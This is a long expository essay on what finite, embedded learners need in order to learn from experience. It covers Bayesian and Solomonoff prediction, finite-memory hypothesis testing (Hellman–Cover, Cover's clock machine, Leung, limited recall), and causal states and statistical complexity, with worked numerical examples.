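# What a finite agent inside its world needs in order to learn from experience: memory, input and time

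## Inductive inference and what the ideal reasoner takes for granted

Inductive inference means forming expectations about what has not been observed from what has. A doctor reasons inductively when she expects a drug to help the next patient because it helped the last fifty. An inductive conclusion can be false even when every observation behind it is correct, whereas a valid deduction from true premises cannot have a false conclusion, because it only draws out what the premises already contain.

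The theory of inductive inference centres on an ideal reasoner that keeps everything it has observed, reads it without error, computes for as long as it needs and stands outside the world it studies. All physical learners, including bacteria, people and computer programs, have limited storage and unreliable senses, take time to work things out, and are part of the world they are trying to predict. How far a learner can fall short of the ideal and still learn is a question about memory, input and what it means for a learner to exist in time.

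### Continuing a sequence

Most people would continue the sequence 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 with a 0, because the block 110 seems to repeat. But that answer doesn't follow from the eight symbols alone. A fair coin tossed eight times would produce this sequence once in 256 attempts on average, and the next toss would be as likely to give a 1 as a 0.

Much of learning can be framed as predicting the next symbol in a string. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, show how to do this for classification. The string lists each past item followed by its class and ends with a new item, whose class is the next thing to predict. The doctor's experience becomes a string of patients and outcomes, ending with a patient whose outcome is still unknown.

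Bayesian updating is the standard method for such problems. The learner gives every hypothesis a weight before any observation, and these starting weights are its prior. After each observation it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. For a hypothesis h and evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

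Suppose the learner gives a prior weight of 1/100 to the hypothesis "the block 110 repeats forever" and 99/100 to "every symbol is a fair coin toss". The eight symbols have a probability of 1 under the repeating rule and 1/256 under the fair coin. Multiplying each prior weight by the matching probability, then rescaling so the weights sum to 1, raises the repeating rule to about 72%. The learner now expects a 0 next with a probability of about 86% (the full 72% plus half of the remaining 28%). If the next symbol is a 0, the repeating rule rises to about 84%, and if it is a 1, the rule falls to zero and stays there.

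### The Solomonoff predictor

Two hypotheses are a small stock. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that in effect considers every pattern a computer could generate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the modern construction. Take a universal machine U, which can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Most of what comes out is rubbish, but some of the random inputs happen to be working programs. Now let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program p of length ℓ(p) comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

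M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over all minimal programs p that make U print a string beginning with x.

Every minimal program that reproduces the data x counts towards M(x), where minimal means that no shorter initial piece of the program would already reproduce x. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. The reasoner predicts that a 1 comes next with probability M(x followed by 1) / M(x). Up to a constant factor, M is also a Bayesian mixture, a weighted sum over an enormous class of hypotheses, so the reasoner is doing ordinary Bayesian updating with an unusually broad prior.

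Its predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities if the sequence comes from any computable process, even a random one such as a biased coin. Bayesian mixtures in general also have a guarantee that needs no assumption about where the data come from. A prediction's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next, so a confident mistake gets a high score. The mixture's total score never exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior weight w by more than −log₂ w. For the repeating rule, which has a weight of 1/100, this limit is less than 6.7, however long the sequence is.

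No computer can run the Solomonoff predictor. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a program can compute, one can build a sequence by always choosing as the next symbol one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So no program can learn every computable pattern. A program can produce approximations that converge to Solomonoff's probabilities, but no one can compute how far off the current approximation is.

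### What the ideal presupposes

Mathematically the predictor is only a function from finite strings to probabilities. That innocent notation grants the reasoner a good deal:

- It has a complete and accurate history. The prediction after a million symbols can depend on any of them, and none of them has faded or changed in storage.
- Its input channel, meaning whatever lets the outside world affect it, comes ready-made. Symbols simply arrive, as clean 0s and 1s.
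- Its observations carry numbers, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, which fix both their order and how many there have been.
- It has unlimited computation.
- It stands outside the world. Nothing in the sequence can damage or rewrite the reasoner.

The outside position is easiest to see once the reasoner also acts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that predicts in Solomonoff's manner and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but whom the game cannot reach. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the same picture and set against it an agent that lives inside the game. Such an embedded agent differs in four ways:

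- it has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- it consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

They warn against treating these features as separate. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, and an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it less clear which outputs are its own.

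An agent's small size does the most direct damage to its Bayesian updating. Convergence is guaranteed only if the prior gives the true hypothesis some weight, a condition called realizability. An agent smaller than its world cannot store even one complete description of that world. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what can then go wrong: the weights may oscillate forever, the stated probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. The bound on the total score still holds, so a small agent can do nearly as well as the best hypothesis it can store. This is useful, though much weaker than finding the truth.

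AIXI runs into a version of this problem despite its unlimited size. An environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class of hypotheses that AIXI considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. Theorists can fix this with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that lets agents and environments belong to the same class. But the resulting agent still has unbounded computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a serious limitation. Proposals for other parts of the difficulty include "bridging hypotheses", which connect an agent's inner data with the physics around it, and logical induction, which is for reasoners that do not yet know what follows from their own beliefs.

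None of Demski and Garrabrant's four features mentions time, although the numbered sequence supplied that for free as well.

### The next state is a function of the state and the observation

A model of a limited learner can be very small. Let the agent state be everything the agent carries from one moment to the next. A fixed update rule f turns the old state and a new observation into the next state:

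sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, oₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t and oₜ the observation. The textbook section *Agents and Environments* reaches this form by considering what an agent can access. One can describe an agent as a function of its whole history, but nobody can build it that way, because at any moment the agent has only its current input and what its state retains of the past.

The textbook's example is a program that buys toilet paper when the price falls below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. To compute that average exactly, the program has to store 20 days of prices. A version that needs less memory stores only a running estimate of the average and, when a new price comes in, uses the estimate in place of the oldest price. The result is no longer the true average, because recent prices weigh more, but the difference hardly matters for shopping.

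Bayesian updating has the same form. *The Bayesian Agent* (2012) starts from an agent that stores every observation and notes that the number of possible states then grows exponentially with time, doubling at each step if observations are binary. A Bayesian agent that knows how its observations arise doesn't need to store them all. It can compute its current belief from its previous belief and the newest observation, and this belief keeps everything in the record that bears on the present state of the world. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. For the two hypotheses about 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, the agent needs only the current odds and its place in the block. But the odds double with every symbol that fits the pattern, so they have no upper limit, and a machine with a fixed number of states can track them only up to some point. The Solomonoff predictor has no comparable shortcut,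 because for every past symbol, however old, some of its hypotheses depend on it.

### Agents without memory

Agents at the far end have a state that depends only on the latest observation, so that sₜ₊₁ = g(oₜ). *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* gives the example of a light-emitting diode, which shines when there is voltage, whatever the voltage was a second ago. A keyboard is also nearly memoryless. It is fairly hard for a physical object to have no memory at all. The diode example was originally an incandescent bulb, until a reader objected that a hot filament has a higher electrical resistance than a cold one, so the bulb's temperature is a memory of its recent past.

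A memoryless agent observing the repeating sequence 1 1 0 1 1 0 ... can safely expect a 1 after each 0. After a 1, the next symbol is a 1 half the time and a 0 the other half, and nothing in the agent's state distinguishes the two cases.

An agent without memory cannot accumulate evidence either. In the repeating sequence, two symbols out of three are 1s, against one in two for a fair coin. If the agent does not know its place in the sequence, a single 1 therefore multiplies the odds on the repeating rule by 4/3, and a single 0 multiplies them by 2/3. A prior of 1% becomes about 1.3% or about 0.7%. After a million symbols, the agent's belief will still be at one of those two values, while an agent that remembers reached 72% at the eighth symbol. The same failure occurs with any sequence, because the state after a million observations is g of the last one, and the earlier ones have no effect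 on it.

### What a finite machine can do

Real learners lie somewhere between the diode and the full record. A 2026 post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, gives an exact account of what finitely many states make possible. Its agent has a finite set of states, a fixed update rule and a fixed rule that emits one action for every observation, with no randomness anywhere. A behaviour is a function from strings of observations to strings of actions. According to the theorem, such an agent can implement a behaviour exactly when three conditions hold:

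- The behaviour preserves length, with one action per observation.
- It depends only on the past, so that further observations never change an action already taken.
- It has finite memory. Put two pasts in the same class if no continuation, however long, would ever make the actions from then on differ. There must be finitely many classes.

The proof is short in both directions. If a finite machine implements the behaviour, two pasts that lead to the same state have the same future, so there cannot be more classes than states. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as a machine's states, because the class of the past and the new observation together determine the next class and the next action.

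Some behaviours pass the test even though they appear to need a long record. Suppose the agent reads a binary number digit by digit and must report, at every step, the remainder of the number so far on division by 3. The number grows without limit, but three states are enough, because the next remainder is that of 2r + b, where r is the current remainder and b is the new digit. Reading 1, 0, 1 gives the remainders 1, 2, 2. Other behaviours fail although they are easy to describe. For example, an agent that outputs a 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square would have to keep a count that has no bound.

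This result is mathematically close to the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory, as the post acknowledges. The post sets learning aside, but the result also applies to any deterministic learning procedure that reads symbols from a finite alphabet and announces a guess from a finite list after each one, because such a procedure is a behaviour in the post's sense. A finite learner of this kind can therefore learn from experience only by moving among a fixed number of summaries of the past.

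The theorem applies only to the agent by itself. If the environment stores the marks that the agent makes and later returns them as observations, it serves as extra memory, and the agent and environment together can do what the agent alone cannot. A Turing machine is the extreme case because its head has finitely many states and the rest of its power comes from a tape on which it can write. A person with a notebook is a milder case. The number of states an agent has therefore determines its limits only if the environment does not store information for it.

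### Measuring what memory holds

Information theory supplies units for all this. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Entropy measures average uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the entropy of X.

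If a coin is known to be fair, earlier tosses give no information about the next one, so remembering them doesn't help. Suppose instead that the coin is picked at random from two, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other tails 90% of the time. A single toss has an entropy of 1 bit. But the next toss matches the last one 82% of the time, which reduces its entropy to 0.68 bits, so remembering one toss gives 0.32 bits of information about the next. A long record almost identifies the coin and reduces the entropy of the next toss to 0.47 bits, so the entire past gives 0.53 bits. An agent that remembers only the latest toss never gets more than 0.32 bits. Once an agent knows which coin it has, it no longer needs to remember any of the tosses.

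An agent's state can also never hold more information about the world than its starting state and input channel have supplied. This follows from the data processing inequality, which *The Bayesian Agent* invokes. A computation on observations can preserve or lose information about the world, but it cannot add any.

### Why memory and input are not enough

A learner with perfect memory and perfect input can still learn nothing if its prior gives the same probability to every binary sequence of the same length. Each string of t symbols then has probability 2^(−t). The probability that a 1 comes next is 2^(−(t+1)) divided by 2^(−t), which is one half whatever the string, even after a billion 1s in a row. Such a prior amounts to a firm belief that past symbols carry no information about future ones.

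With less extreme priors, the same data can move a prediction in different directions. A comment on *The Bayesian Agent* gives the example of drawing three red jellybeans from a bowl without putting them back. If the bowl began with ten red and ten white, the chance that the next bean is red drops to 7/17. If a monkey filled the bowl by choosing a colour at random for each bean, the chance stays at 1/2. If the proportion was entirely unknown, the chance rises to 4/5.

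In the minimal model, the prior is partly in the starting state and partly in the update rule. *The Bayesian Agent* describes a rover bound for Mars, whose designers build the strength of Martian gravity into its software and leave it to measure the wind. The rover can learn about the wind only because someone decided beforehand what kind of thing wind is and how fast it might change.

Researchers disagree about how much a general preference for simplicity can do here. Rathmanner and Hutter dismiss the assumption that all data sets are equally likely as absurd for any real situation, and they take Solomonoff's prior to show that general learning is possible if the world has structure of any kind. Sterkenburg replies that the predictor is reliable because it includes every computable hypothesis, and that the preference for short programs adds nothing to the proof. Which programs are short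 also depends on the choice of universal machine, and a bad choice can make the prior what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls "dogmatic". Sterkenburg's position is stronger for finite learners, because any computable approximation loses the universal guarantee and has to rely on the particular patterns it favours.

Putnam's construction shows that, for any n, no machine with n states predicts well all the patterns that machines with n states can produce. If a machine with n states guesses each next symbol and is always fed the opposite, its state determines the next symbol and therefore its next state, so some state must recur within n steps. From then on, the sequence repeats with a period of at most n, and the machine guesses every symbol wrong. Another machine with no more states could guess all of those symbols correctly by cycling through the same pattern.

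### Four senses of being in time

Learners are in time in more than one way, and a learner can be in time in one sense without being so in another.

In the weakest sense, time means only that data arrive in order. *Agents and Environments* models time as a series of points, each with a next one, not necessarily at equal intervals, and requires only that what an agent does at one point never depends on later input. The update rule needs at least this much. Whether the order also carries information depends on the hypotheses. For the coin from the pocket, only the numbers of heads and tails matter, so shuffling the record would change no belief, whereas the pattern in 1 1 0 1 1 0 lies entirely in the order.

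A learner may also have a clock, meaning access from outside its own state to the number of steps that have passed. The Solomonoff predictor automatically has one, because the length of its history is the step number. The finite-state agents of the theorem are time-invariant machines, which means that their update rule is the same at every step, and any timekeeping uses up states. Such a machine needs ten states to emit a 1 at every tenth step, and even then it tracks only its position in the ten-step cycle, not the total number of steps.

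Computing also takes time. An agent can observe and act within the same step if steps are long, but if they are short, its action responds to an observation from some steps earlier, and the world has changed since. An ideal reasoner ignores this delay, but anyone who tried to use the Solomonoff predictor would have to stop the approximation at some point and announce a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that any computable rule for when to stop destroys the guarantee that made the predictor attractive.

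The last sense belongs to physics. Footprints and photographs record the past but not the future. The formula sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, oₜ) has this asymmetry built in, since it makes the new state depend on the old one, but it does not explain it. One could write the same kind of formula for a world whose laws work equally well in both directions of time. To explain why a piece of matter in that world holds traces only of its past, we would need facts about the matter that the formula does not contain.

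## Telling two coins apart with a few memory states

Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. The heads coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the tails coin lands heads 40% of the time. A learner that counts heads and tails without limit can eventually make its chance of picking the wrong coin as small as required, but a machine with a fixed number of states cannot. *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) derives the exact lower limit on such a machine's long-run chance of error.

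The machine is time-invariant, with m states, no clock and a fixed update rule that may use random numbers as well as the tosses. Each state stands for a guess, "heads coin" or "tails coin", and after every toss the machine outputs its current state's guess. Its error is the long-run fraction of wrong guesses. The designer knows both biases and can fit the rule to them, so the machine has only one bit to learn, namely which coin is being tossed.

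### The floor under the error

The likelihood ratio of a toss is its probability with the heads coin divided by its probability with the tails coin. That gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for heads and 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 for tails. Let γ be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest, which is 2.25 here. If both coins are equally likely at the start, no machine with m states can have an error below

1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

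For these coins the floor is 0.40 with 2 states, about 0.165 with 5 and about 0.025 with 10.

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a survey by Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), outlines the proof, which rests on a limit to how much evidence one state can provide. For a machine that can get from any of its states to any other, the evidence from a state is the fraction of time the machine spends there with the heads coin divided by the fraction it spends there with the tails coin. If this ratio is 3, finding the machine in that state is evidence of 3 to 1 for the heads coin.

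We can order the states by their ratios, from lowest to highest, and draw a line between two neighbours. In the long run the machine crosses the line upwards as often as downwards, whichever coin is tossed. Replacing the tails coin with the heads coin multiplies the upward crossings by at most 1.5 times the ratio just below the line, because no toss becomes more than 1.5 times as likely and no state below the line has a higher ratio. By the same reasoning, it multiplies the downward crossings by at least 2/3 times the ratio just above the line. The two kinds of crossing must still balance, so the ratio just above the line can be at most 1.5 ÷ 2/3 = 2.25 times the ratio just below it. This limit is γ, and it applies to every pair of neighbouring states.

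With m states there are m − 1 steps, so the highest ratio, λ_max, is at most γ^(m−1) times the lowest, λ_min. Let α be the error with the heads coin and β the error with the tails coin. The states that guess "tails coin" take up a fraction α of the time with the heads coin and 1 − β with the tails coin, so α ≥ λ_min × (1 − β). For the other states, 1 − α ≤ λ_max × β. Together these give

αβ / ((1 − α)(1 − β)) ≥ 1/γ^(m−1)

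and setting α = β yields the floor. A machine that cannot get from every state to every other does no better than the floor for one state fewer.

The odds across ten states span a factor of 2.25⁹, or about 1,480. The best split is even, with odds of 38 to 1 for the heads coin in one end state and 38 to 1 against it in the other. A machine that spent all its time in those two states would still be wrong about once in 39 guesses.

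Hellman and Cover's general formula also covers unequal priors, which can make a small memory useless. Suppose the heads coin has a prior of 90%. To change the guess, a memory state would have to be more than 9 times as likely under the tails coin as under the heads coin, but with three states that ratio varies only by a factor of about 5. A three-state machine might as well ignore the tosses and always name the heads coin.

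### A counter that rarely leaves its end states

The obvious machine is a counter whose states form a row. Heads moves it up one state and tails moves it down one, but it stays put if a flip would move it past either end. It guesses "heads coin" in the upper half and "tails coin" in the lower half. With ten states, the counter is wrong 11.6% of the time, far above the floor of 2.5%.

The plain counter's states are already as far apart as the proof allows, since its top state is worth the full 38 to 1. But with the heads coin it spends only about a third of its time there. It often sits in the middle, where the evidence is as weak as 1.5 to 1. Hellman and Cover's machine corrects this by changing what happens at the two ends:

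1. Between the ends, the machine moves up on heads and down on tails, like the plain counter.
2. In the top state it stays on heads. On tails it draws a random number and moves down only with a small probability δ.
3. In the bottom state it stays on tails, and on heads it moves up only with probability δ.

Because the machine rarely leaves an end state, it spends 1/δ times as long in each one relative to the middle states, whichever coin is being tossed. Each state is therefore as strong evidence as before, but the machine spends more time in the two end states, which give the strongest evidence. With δ = 1/100, the ten-state machine's error falls to about 2.8%, and it approaches 2.5% as δ shrinks. If the coins' biases do not mirror each other, the two end states need different exit probabilities. If an observation has more than two possible outcomes, the machine moves only on those that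 best distinguish the coins.

But δ can't be zero. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) works through the three-state case, where the lowest error for these coins has a floor of about 0.31. Making δ small brings the error as close to this floor as one likes. At δ = 0, however, a machine that starts in the middle moves to one end on the first toss and stays there, so it is wrong 40% of the time. There is therefore no best machine, because none reaches the floor and another can always get closer.

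This also explains why endless data do not remove the floor. A machine that can lock itself into a guess does so after a finite number of tosses, and those tosses may be misleading. If a machine never locks, some fixed run of bad luck will move it from the right end to the wrong one, and that run keeps occurring in an endless series of tosses. The ten-state machine with δ = 1/100 takes about 19,000 tosses on average to move from the right end to the wrong one, and about 500 to return. More tosses only add more of these cycles. A learner that keeps a full count becomes safer over time, because overturning a large lead takes a long run of bad luck.

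The same figures show how much a low δ slows learning. Someone who has only 200 tosses should not choose the δ that is best for an infinite number. Samaniego (1975) studied how to set δ when the number of tosses is fixed, in *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata*.

A machine with more memory states can still make more errors if it uses them badly. Storing the last nine tosses takes 2⁹ = 512 states, and a machine that goes by the majority of those tosses is wrong 27% of the time. With only four states, Hellman and Cover's method gets the error rate close to 23%. The 512-state machine wastes states recording the order of the tosses, and it keeps no information about the thousands of tosses before them.

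### Randomness in place of memory

The machine's random numbers carry no information about the coin, yet they reduce its error. For the 60% and 40% coins, the gain is modest:

| States | Lowest possible error | Error of the plain counter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 11.6% |
| 18 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

For this pair of coins, a plain counter needs 18 states to match a ten-state machine that uses random numbers. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any number of states there are other pairs for which every machine of that size without random numbers does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state machine with random numbers is almost never wrong.

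For example, suppose one coin lands heads once in ten tosses on average and the other once in a million. A two-state machine can switch its guess to the first coin whenever it sees heads, and switch back to the second with a probability of about 1 in 3,000 on each tail. Its error is about 0.3%. Without random numbers, it would have to switch back on the first tail, and it would then be wrong 90% of the time with the first coin. A machine without random numbers can make switching back rare by waiting for a long unbroken run of tails, but it needs more states to count them. Matching the 0.3% error this way takes a run of about 49 tails, which requires about 50 states.

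In a machine without random numbers, any single step that can happen is at least as probable as the less likely side of the coin. The machine can make an event rarer only by requiring several steps in a row, and each added step takes more memory. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz base their lower bound on this limit in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*.

Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that the loss from doing without random numbers looks much smaller when memory is measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. For every problem there is a fixed number b such that, whatever B is, the best machine without random numbers with B + b bits beats the best randomised machine with B bits. For the 60% and 40% coins, going from 10 states to 18 adds 0.85 bits, and the extra memory needed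 stays below one bit for any larger number of states.

His argument needs only a family of machines that use no random numbers and whose error falls exponentially with the number of states. The plain counter is such a machine if one coin favours heads and the other favours tails. If both coins favour heads, say at 90% and 70%, the counter drifts to the top with either of them. Hellman solves this by reading the tosses in blocks. For these two coins, the machine could read ten tosses at a time, move up if all ten are heads and move down if the first is tails. The 90% coin then moves it up in 35% of blocks and down in 10%, while the 70% coin moves it up in 3% and down in 30%. Keeping track of its place within a block multiplies the number of states by a fixed factor, which adds a fixed number of bits of memory.

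Both results are correct because b depends on the problem. Berg and colleagues confirmed that no upper limit on the factor in the number of states holds for every problem. The factor grows without bound as one coin's probability of heads approaches one while the other's stays fixed below one half. Hellman's reply is therefore useful for one given problem and plenty of memory, but of little use for a machine with a handful of states, because b may be many times its memory.

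Hellman acknowledged that a digital computer has no natural source of random numbers. A machine could extract them from the coin tosses, but it would then have to store them, and Berg and colleagues point out that this takes memory too. Randomness therefore saves memory only if something outside the agent state supplies it when it is needed.

### A clock in place of memory

In 1969 Thomas Cover described a four-state machine whose error goes to zero. The lower bound on error does not apply to it because its update rule can depend on how many tosses have occurred, so the machine has a clock.

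Four states amount to two bits. One bit holds the current guess, and the other is a flag. The clock divides the tosses into alternating heads blocks and tails blocks. The flag goes up at the start of a heads block, and the first tail brings it down for the rest of the block. If the flag is still up at the end, every toss in the block was heads, and the guess becomes "heads coin". Otherwise the guess stays the same. Tails blocks work the same way with heads and tails swapped.

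The blocks have to get longer at the right speed. For the 60% and 40% coins, let the i-th block of each kind contain about log₂ i tosses. The chance that the i-th heads block succeeds is then about

- 0.6^(log₂ i) = i^(−0.74) with the heads coin
- 0.4^(log₂ i) = i^(−1.32) with the tails coin

The sum of the first chance over all i is infinite, and the sum of the second is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, independent events whose probabilities have an infinite sum keep happening forever, and events whose probabilities have a finite sum eventually stop. So with the heads coin, heads blocks keep succeeding forever and tails blocks succeed only finitely often. After the last successful tails block, the next successful heads block sets the guess to "heads coin" for good.

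The machine is very slow. The thousandth heads block has about ten tosses, and it succeeds with a probability of only 0.6% even with the heads coin. With the tails coin the probability is 0.01%, and the ratio between the two keeps growing as the blocks get longer. The run of misleading tosses needed to overturn a correct guess also gets longer forever, whereas in a machine without a clock its length is fixed. The machine does this without ever storing the length.

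Later work lowered the number of states. According to Berg and colleagues, Jack Koplowitz proved that a machine with a clock needs M + 1 states to tell M hypotheses apart with an error that goes to zero, and that M + 1 are always enough. Two coins therefore take three states. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing by Finite Memory Algorithms* (Yakowitz, 1974) had shown that one state per hypothesis is enough in many cases, so the extra state appears to be needed to cover every case. *Finite memory hypothesis testing with dependent samples* (Koplowitz, 1979) extended the three-state result to a class of processes in which each outcome may depend on earlier ones.

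With a clock, a machine with only eight states can determine whether a coin's probability of heads is a rational number, as Hirschler and Cover (1975) showed in *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter*. The machine makes only finitely many mistakes, except for a set of irrational values that a number picked at random has zero probability of falling in. It works through a list of all the rational numbers, testing more of them in each cycle and testing each one more narrowly. It never stores its place in the list, because the clock gives the number of the current toss, which determines that place.

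An obvious objection to using a clock is that it is a form of memory. A machine that keeps its own clock for n tosses needs about log₂ n bits, or n states, so the memory it needs grows without limit over an endless series. Cover himself wrote that the toss number must come from outside for the memory to be truly finite. Berg and colleagues leave clocks out of their survey for this reason and call some results that clocks make possible absurd.

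The objection is correct about what a self-contained machine needs. But a clock reads the same whichever coin is being tossed, so it carries no evidence about which coin it is, and everything the machine has learned is in its two bits. Cover's machine does not need the number of the toss. It needs a signal at the end of each block and an indication of which kind comes next, and a process elsewhere in the world could provide both. Whether the four-state result applies to an agent inside a world depends on whether that world contains a reliable timekeeper that the agent can read. An agent without one has to work out the time from its own memory, which something may have altered.

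### Small worlds and big worlds

With two hypotheses, the lowest achievable error falls so fast as memory states are added that a few dozen states are enough for almost any purpose. Memory becomes scarce when there are many hypotheses, and for some kinds of rule the memory needed grows with the size of the rule. Leung studies a decision maker with M memory states who has to find out which of N hypotheses is true. Leung calls the world small if N/M is small and big otherwise, so the same problem can be a small world for one person and a big world for someone with fewer memory states.

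In a small world, the best machine behaves almost like a Bayesian, who would eventually choose correctly every time. Leung proves that the long-run loss is below K × r^((M−1)/N), with the exponent rounded down to a whole number, where K and r are constants of the problem and r is less than 1. An extra memory state always helps. In a big world, the best machine may never name some hypotheses, whatever the evidence.

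Suppose there are three equally likely hypotheses and three memory states. Each observation points to the true hypothesis with probability 1/2 and to each of the others with probability 1/4. A machine with one state per hypothesis, which always moves to the state for the hypothesis that the latest observation favours, is right half the time. Another machine uses all three states as a Hellman–Cover counter for the first two hypotheses and never guesses the third. It is right about 80% of the time if one of the first two is true and never if the third is true, so it is right 53% of the time on average. The counter is right more often than the first machine as long as an observation is less than three times as likely under the hypothesis it favours as under either of the others. With stronger evidence, the machine with one state per hypothesis is right more often.

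Leung compares this neglect to familiar errors of judgement. Someone who blames every team failure on a colleague's lack of ability, and never considers their own, behaves like a machine that has dropped the hypotheses in which that person's ability is low. Two people with the same prior and the same endless public evidence can also disagree forever if one has more memory than the other. In the model, such behaviour can be the best use of a small memory. This doesn't show that limited memory is why people behave this way, since overconfidence from any other source would look the same. The model also assumes that the decision maker chooses the whole update rule in advance, knowing fully how the observations arise, which is a demanding assumption for someone with little memory.

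### Recalling a random part of the past

People seem to recall particular episodes, and not always the same ones, in addition to keeping a running summary. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) models an agent who has had t experiences and recalls each with probability k/t, independently of the others. Once t is large, the agent recalls k experiences on average, however long its history. It then forms its beliefs afresh from that sample, as if nothing else had happened.

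Such an agent's beliefs never settle. If it watches the 60% coin and recalls k = 10 tosses on average, it names the wrong coin about 27% of the time, whether it has seen a thousand tosses or a billion. Knowing that it forgets would not help, because recall doesn't depend on how a toss came out, so the sample is already unbiased. Only a larger k helps, and as k grows the outcomes approach those of perfect memory. Because accuracy depends on the number of experiences recalled, an agent that recalled a fixed 1% of its past could eventually have a sample of any size.

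Fudenberg and colleagues use the model to explain why people respond too little to large samples, and why neutral reminders of past gym visits get people to go more often. Their agent stores its whole past and is limited only in what it can retrieve, so it is not a finite machine in Hellman and Cover's sense. They cite psychological evidence that retrieval is the main limit on human memory.

Storing past episodes is a poor use of memory for the coin problem. A ten-state counter holds 3.3 bits and can get its error down to almost 2.5%, about a tenth of the error of the agent that recalls ten tosses. But the counter is useful only for the question it was designed to answer. If someone later asks whether heads tends to follow heads, its state is of no use, whereas an agent that has stored past episodes can go back to them. Fudenberg and colleagues give a similar reason for assuming that people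 return to their experiences. When the same data bear on many decisions, storing the data takes less room than storing every conclusion that might matter later.

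## Predicting a sequence that has a hidden state

An agent that knows which coin it has needs no memory of past tosses to predict the next one, because the tosses do not affect one another. Many other sources have a hidden state, which changes as they run and which an observer cannot see directly. To predict such a source, an agent has to keep track of its state, and how much memory this takes depends on the source.

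### Causal states

In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed a way to measure this demand. They grouped the possible pasts of a source into classes called causal states, where two pasts share a state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A fair coin has only one causal state, because no past changes the odds of the next toss. A sequence that repeats the block 1 1 0 has three, one for each place in the block.

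The statistical complexity of a source is the entropy of its causal states:

C = −Σ P(s) × log₂ P(s), where P(s) is the fraction of time the source spends in causal state s.

The memory required is 0 bits for the coin and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the repeating sequence. So a source that is impossible to predict can require less memory than one that is perfectly predictable.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that no smaller memory is enough for optimal prediction. The argument has three steps:

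1. The causal state predicts as well as the whole past does, because all the pasts in it give the same probabilities.
2. Suppose some other summary of the past predicts equally well. None of its classes can mix pasts from two causal states. If one did, the agent would have to predict with an average of two different distributions, and an average of different distributions has more entropy than they have on average.
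3. Each class of the summary therefore lies inside a single causal state, so anyone who knows the class also knows the causal state. The summary must have at least as much entropy as the causal states.

If the two entropies are equal, the summary is the set of causal states under other names, except for pasts that have zero probability. Causal states are also easy to update, because the current state and the next symbol determine the next state.

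The theorem is about predicting futures of every length, but an agent that predicts only the next symbol needs the same states if it has to keep predicting as the sequence continues. In the repeating sequence, a 1 follows both the 0 and the first 1 of the block. An agent could treat these two places as one and still predict the next symbol correctly. After seeing that 1, however, it would not know whether to expect another 1 or a 0.

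*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that several fields arrived at this idea independently, including the branch of reinforcement learning that defines a state by what it predicts. *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition* (Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle, 2022) proves a similar uniqueness result for an agent that acts on its environment. There is a unique minimal set of distinctions that the agent must make for its past actions and sensations to determine reliably what it will sense next. If the agent only has to be able to reach a certain goal, there can be several minimal sets, so two agents could succeed at the same task while remembering different things.

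### The even process

The even process is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s between two 0s always come in blocks of even length, as in 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0. A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", produces it:

- In the even state, it emits a 0 with probability 1/2 and stays there, or emits a 1 and moves to the odd state.
- In the odd state, it always emits a 1 and returns to the even state.

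The machine moves to the odd state on half of its steps from the even state, and it stays there for only one step. It therefore spends half as much time in the odd state as in the even one, which gives probabilities of 2/3 for even and 1/3 for odd. These are also the causal states, so the statistical complexity is

C = −(2/3) × log₂(2/3) − (1/3) × log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

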